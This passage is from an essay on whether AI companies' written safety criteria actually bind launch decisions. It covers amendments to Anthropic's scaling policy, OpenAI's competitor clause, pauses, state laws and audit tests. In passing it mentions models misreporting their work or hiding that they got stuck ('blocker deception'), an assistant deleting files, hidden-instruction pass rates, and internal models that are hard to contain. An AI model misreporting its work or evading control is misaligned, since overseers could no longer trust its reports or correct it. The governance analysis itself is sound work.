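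OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate honesty section called "Blocker Deception". In software, a blocker is an obstacle that stops work, so the name suggests a test of whether the model admits that it got stuck. The GPT-6 card had no section of that name, and its tests for deceiving users covered coding tasks and a broken search tool. If the new section grew out of the GPT-6.1 cancellation, OpenAI has turned the objection into something the next reviewer can measure, as drafters should when a reviewer refuses a launch on grounds the criteria don't list.

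The earlier card provides three useful reference tests for staying within authorised scope. They check whether a model accepts a rejection by an automatic reviewer, heeds warnings, and resists cheating on the hacking exercises. GPT-6.2 should be compared with GPT-6, not the cancelled GPT-6.1, on both scope and honesty. Suppose GPT-6 misreported its work in 2% of tasks, GPT-6.1 in 6% and GPT-6.2 in 4%. OpenAI could truthfully announce a one-third improvement over GPT-6.1, but GPT-6.2 would still mislead customers twice as often as the model they had in September.

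### Harm before a release

A week after that launch, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether future models should stay inside the companies permanently.

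Public refusals are also a poor measure of how often reviewers block launches. Outsiders can see when a company cancels a model it has announced, but they don't see the internal models that never get a name or a release date. They can't tell whether a reviewer blocked those models, an executive lost interest or the engineers kept working. The single cancellation of GPT-6.1 therefore doesn't show that reviewers rarely block launches.

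### Do the criteria bind the leaders?

Astra is the main evidence that written criteria are now binding. OpenAI had included a Critical level in its first framework in December 2023, long before any model came near it. In August 2026, it paused work within days of new test results, without having to debate whether such a model deserved special treatment. Its leaders accepted delays and a large computing bill, and the work resumed in stages as each part met the new security rules. In April 2025, by contrast, a few testers were uneasy about the GPT-4o update, but no criterion covered their concern and the update was not delayed.

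A sceptic would reply that the leaders did what they wanted each time. They launched the GPT-4o update over an objection. They delayed the downloadable model and cancelled GPT-6.1 without citing any limit, so they evidently did not need one. With Astra they followed the framework, but they also decided when its safeguards were sufficient. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models became too powerful to control. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

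The sceptic's view probably holds for final decisions but not for what happens before them. The Critical threshold changed how OpenAI's staff handled Astra in August, including which computers it could run on and who watched it. Those changes didn't depend on whether an executive felt worried on a particular day. But under the framework, the release itself depended on whether the leaders were satisfied, and they said they were.

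The two explanations predict different things only when a reviewer and a decision owner disagree. The public record of these launches contains two clear disagreements, one over the time for testing GPT-4o in 2024 and one over the flattering update in 2025. The objectors lost both, and they had no failed criterion to point to in either case. In 2026, OpenAI's leaders seem to have agreed with their researchers about both Astra models. Nobody outside the companies has yet seen a case where a model missed a published limit, its launch date had already been announced, and the company's chief executive wanted to release it anyway.

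## Keeping the criteria from being rewritten, and checking that they bind

A company can avoid that confrontation by loosening the limit before the model fails it. The model then meets every criterion in force on launch day, so nobody has to override a reviewer or sign a waiver. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company has published nine versions since September 2023, with notes on most of the changes.

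### A promise to pause

The original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build a model but could not yet meet the safeguards for that model's level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, calls this perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

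One trigger for level 3 safeguards was a model's success at half of a listed set of tasks, chosen to reveal an early ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic also wrote that if its competitors' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". But it allowed itself an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, as Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

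The policy loosened in small steps. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the self-replication trigger into a "checkpoint" that led to more testing instead of stricter safeguards. It also widened the exception for competitors. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and that the new policy extended the limit to six months. The company argued that rushed tests are worse, which is probably true. But Mulloy's team came to accept deeper O-ring erosion in the same way, by raising a limit after exceeding it.

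In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels.

### Eight days before a launch

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to its level 3 security standard, which is meant to prevent theft of a model's weights. Eight days later, it launched Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards. Before the amendment, the only insiders excluded from the threats the standard covered were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The amendment excluded every "sophisticated insider", which broadly meant employees with access to the systems that handle the weights.

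Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users bypassing the model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the weights. Critics objected to the timing and to the word "few", since nobody outside the company could tell how many employees it meant.

The reasoning may well be sound, but Anthropic's published explanation doesn't include whether the company met the older standard on 14 May. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the amendment was just a correction or removed a ground for refusal eight days before a reviewer would have needed it.

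### The end of the unilateral pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The table compares the conditions for holding back a model in four versions.

| Version | When Anthropic must hold a model back | What competitors change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever it can't meet the safeguards for the model's level | Nothing, short of an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Unless its safeguards keep the risk of catastrophe "below acceptable levels" | It may lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
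| 3.0, February 2026 | For the most capable models, if it has a clear lead or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards | They determine whether the promise applies at all |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, but it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too | As in 3.0 |

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it kept its level 3 protections regardless of what its competitors do.

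Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change in a post. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial hadn't settled the question, partly because stronger models existed by the time it ended. Governments had done less than the company had hoped. Some of the safeguards that later levels seemed to need were also beyond what any single company could achieve. For example, the research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

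Its broadest argument was that if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace. Williams and Freund add that when crossing a threshold means an expensive pause, a company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed it.

They were still worried, because they thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have attracted public scrutiny, they argued, and the company will attract much less if it admits to a high risk in a report and justifies the launch anyway. They also complained that the company would be "grading its own homework". But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep.

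It was only partly true that Anthropic made this change before its models reached the later levels, though even that was an improvement on the 2025 footnote. On 10 February the company had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Under the old policy, a model that crossed that threshold obliged Anthropic to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later. By then Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of what the written case would have, but it was no longer obliged to make that case.

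### A threshold met, and a pause that nothing required

The new policy still has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Roughly, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause. On 8 July 2026, in version 3.4, Anthropic narrowed the threshold so that it would not be met if AI tools merely made up for a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stayed level. The cut-off date for the models in its August risk report was a week later.

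In that report, the company estimated an acceleration of less than two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR, which saw a private version, calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

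On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. Zinner, who compared successive versions of the filing, found no separate announcement. Under the policy, meeting the threshold means Anthropic must keep fuller records, watch employees and AI systems more closely, and do more security research. It did not have to stop any launch, and a delay would become compulsory only in one of the two situations that depend on competitors.

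Anthropic then paused anyway, and on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had held back the general release of new frontier models because the filters that detect misuse weren't good enough (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It also postponed the first stage of training for its next model until at least January. Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

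Anthropic paused nine months after withdrawing a written promise to pause, which counts against the view that a pause needs such a promise behind it. The pause also counts slightly against the argument that it is too expensive for a company to pause alone. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news, though a share price can move for many reasons. Anthropic also wasn't quite alone, because OpenAI had already paused training twice that year.

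But how long the pause lasts depends on the people who ordered it. Amodei said it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but he gave no figure that would satisfy them. If he is satisfied in January and a reviewer isn't, the reviewer will have no figure to cite. When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, version 3.4 was still current.

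### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains a similar exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical capability system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

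These conditions are better than those on most exceptions, and OpenAI isn't known to have used the clause. The logic is also sound for some harms. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company prevents little harm by refusing to help him.

This reasoning fails when each new system adds to the harm. Plover 4 does no less harm by deleting files if a competitor's assistant deletes files too, and a competitor's badly controlled research system doesn't make OpenAI's safer. OpenAI's clause covers all the framework's main categories, including AI that improves itself, where a second uncontrolled system would add to the danger.

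Proposed changes to the framework go through the same process as a release, so the people who judge whether the conditions hold also want to launch. OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, which may remove or expand the clause.

### Why such clauses give way at the wrong moment

A competitor's launch is one of the main causes of schedule pressure. Customers start to leave, journalists write comparisons, and managers ask why their own model is still in testing. A criterion that depends on competitors becomes weaker on the same day as the launch that causes this pressure.

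In the escape-clause example, an override cost of 10 protected a correct refusal even after the benefit of launching had risen to 12, but a cost of 3 did not. If the criterion is fixed, the decision owner must override the reviewer and incur the cost of 10. A clause about competitors lets her lower the requirement and publish a notice instead, at a cost that may be only 3. She then launches a model she should have held back, and on record, it met the criteria.

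Promising to stay safer than the competitor doesn't fully solve this, because companies know little about one another's safeguards. Suppose Plover and a rival assistant each let through 2% of hidden instructions, and each company may relax its limit to just under the other's failure rate. Suppose also that each company overestimates the other's rate by a fifth. Plover's maker estimates the rival's rate at 2.4% and lets its own rise to 2.3%. The rival estimates Plover's rate at almost 2.8% and lets its own rise to 2.7%. Plover's maker then estimates the rival's rate at 3.2% and lets its own rise to 3.1%. Both companies believe they have kept their promise, but Plover's failure rate has risen by more than half.

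A fixed criterion has the opposite weakness. The company may scrap it when keeping it becomes too much of a sacrifice, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Suppose a fixed criterion would stop 90 of 100 dangerous launches, but the company abandons it in half the cases where it applies, so it stops only 45. A looser criterion that stops 60, and that the company always keeps, does better. Nobody knows the real figures for an AI company, so neither kind is always the better choice. But the drafter can make abandoning a fixed criterion slower and more public than granting a single waiver.

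### Rules for changing the criteria

Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

Anthropic records its reasons for changes in a changelog, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the old wording of safety goals that the company has completed or changed. If the company wants to justify a launch mainly by the risks that other developers already pose, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. But the trust has no vote on amendments to the policy.

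A stronger rule might read like this:

A change counts as a loosening if it would allow any launch that the present text would block. The board's safety committee must approve any loosening. It takes effect 90 days after the company publishes it and applies only to launches whose final testing starts after that date. The company must also publish the reasons for the change, name every planned launch it affects, and state whether each one meets the present text. The reviewer may tighten a criterion immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the committee confirms it. These rules also apply to changes to the rules themselves.

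The notice period has to be longer than the time between a team's first bad test result and its launch date. Otherwise the team can see the result, ask for an amendment and still launch on time. Plover 4 had four weeks between its freeze and its earliest launch date, so a month's notice would be too short.

The company can amend the criteria at any time, but the new text applies only to launches that haven't yet reached final testing. A ban on amendments while any launch is under review would stop a company that releases something every month from ever correcting a mistake in its criteria.

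Under this rule, Anthropic's amendment of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 12 August, so Anthropic would have had to judge Claude Opus 4 by the older standard. If the only failure had concerned insiders, and the argument about insiders was sound, a waiver would have let the launch go ahead. Unlike an amendment, which applies to every later launch, a waiver covers one launch and expires.

Tightening the criteria has to be quicker than loosening them because of cases like Challenger. A rule that froze all changes would have supported Mulloy's complaint about the timing of Thiokol's limit. Under this rule, Thiokol's engineers could have set their 53°F limit that evening, and NASA would have had 30 days to find out whether it was right. A reviewer could abuse this by inventing a new limit for each launch, so somebody else has to confirm any new limit.

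People will disagree about which changes loosen the criteria. In May 2026, about two weeks before it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The old text covered models that could significantly help an expert team make a weapon far worse than COVID-19. The new text is stricter in that it covers weapons comparable to COVID-19. It is looser in that it applies only if the model can replace a world-leading specialist. The definition in the sample rule settles such cases. This change would count as a loosening and have to wait, because a model that helps experts without replacing them could pass under the new text but not under the old.

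An organisation can also change what a criterion means without editing its text. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", and a generous reading of "significantly" can loosen a criterion as much as an amendment could. The officer should therefore log each ruling, and the same 90 days should apply to any ruling that allows a launch.

### What laws and outsiders can enforce

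Several laws and agreements now require AI companies to write safety frameworks or to let outsiders check them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Developers can use the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with its AI Act. Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

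| Source of pressure | What it requires | Can it stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developers publish a framework, follow it and review it yearly | No. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation afterwards |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, with reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | No. Fines reach $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code of practice | Companies define acceptable risk in advance and proceed only if they find the risk acceptable | Partly. The company has to stop itself, but under the AI Act the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
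| White House accord | An internal safety team and an outside auditor | No |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Access for outside experts to models and safeguards | No. They can expose a problem, within agreed rules on publication |
| Anthropic's own outside reviews | A yearly check on procedure, and reviews of some risk reports | No |

SB 53 comes closest to giving a company's own criteria legal force, because it makes it illegal for a developer to violate its own framework. But the developer may change that framework, and has 30 days after a significant change to publish the new text and its reasons. It could apparently loosen a criterion, launch a model the next day, and explain the change weeks later. New York's legislature originally passed a bill that banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version, which follows California's approach, omits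 the ban.

Companies can also decide which document the law applies to. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose. Breaching the better-known policy may therefore not break any law.

The European code has the strictest wording. Its signatories must set *risk acceptance criteria*, usually as measurable levels of risk with a safety margin, before they decide whether to go ahead. They must also send the regulator their framework and any updates. The company still judges whether its own model is acceptable, as OpenAI's leaders judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, but under the code a regulator with the power to withdraw the model can disagree.

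Outside reviewers can mostly only expose a breach after it happens. Anthropic's yearly review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could find that the company had followed every required step while weakening a criterion. The accord's auditors will start work before they have a standard to apply, because the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report was more substantive. Anthropic could remove confidential information from it, but METR could disclose the removals and whether its conclusions depended on what was missing.

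Lohmann's account of audiences suggests that exposure may still deter the next breach if enough people care. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would go further, with compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. Johnson reported that Amodei would let a federal centre decide when a pause in training is warranted. That would be a veto from outside the company, which none of the American measures in the table provides.

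### Tests for an auditor

An auditor who wants to know whether a veto works can start with records that most companies already have.

| Test | What the auditor does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and delays | Counts them per launch, including refusals that the reviewer withdrew | None in a long series of launches |
| Waivers | Divides waivers by the number of times a criterion applied | Most triggered criteria end in a waiver |
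| Amendment dates | Sets each loosening beside the next launch, then judges that launch by the old text | A launch that passes only under the new text |
| Rehearsed refusal | Plants a failing result in a minor release and watches what happens | The release goes ahead, or nobody knows whom to call |
| Last launch stopped | Asks reviewers, engineers and the decision owner separately | No answer, or different answers |

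The timing of a loosened criterion is weaker evidence of motive than it looks, especially when a company launches often. If a company launches six times a year, the two weeks before each launch add up to 23% of the year. Three out of four loosenings would fall in those periods by chance only about 4% of the time, so that pattern would need explaining. But if the company launches every month, those periods add up to 46% of the year, and the same pattern would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. This is why the auditor should also judge the launch by the old text, since the result doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

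A rehearsal can test things that a review of the paperwork can't, such as whether the release software blocks a launch when the reviewer says no. The government investigators who sent a fake trial to three ethics boards ran a similar test. One senior person outside the project should know about the rehearsal so that she can stop it before the release reaches customers. Passing a few rehearsals is only weak evidence that the system works, but even one failure gives the company a specific problem to fix.

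A record with no refusals is the hardest result to interpret. It may mean that teams fix their problems before the review, which is what Kydland and Prescott would hope for. It may also mean that the criteria are too mild, that nobody detects the triggers, or that reviewers back down in private.

Suppose an auditor thinks a company's reviewers are equally likely to be effective or to approve everything. Effective reviewers would refuse 5% of launches. After 20 launches without a refusal, the probability that the reviewers approve everything rises only to about 74%, because effective reviewers would produce the same record 36% of the time. After 100 such launches, the auditor can almost rule out that they are effective. But if the criteria work so well that only 1% of launches still deserve a refusal, even 100 launches without one would be unsurprising from effective reviewers.

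The auditor can separate these explanations by looking earlier in the process. If the criteria changed what the teams did, she will find failed tests from months before the review, repairs that followed, and launch dates that moved. She should also ask the reviewers about the last launch they stopped or delayed. A good reviewer who has never refused a launch can usually describe a project that came back late because its team knew she would refuse it as it was.
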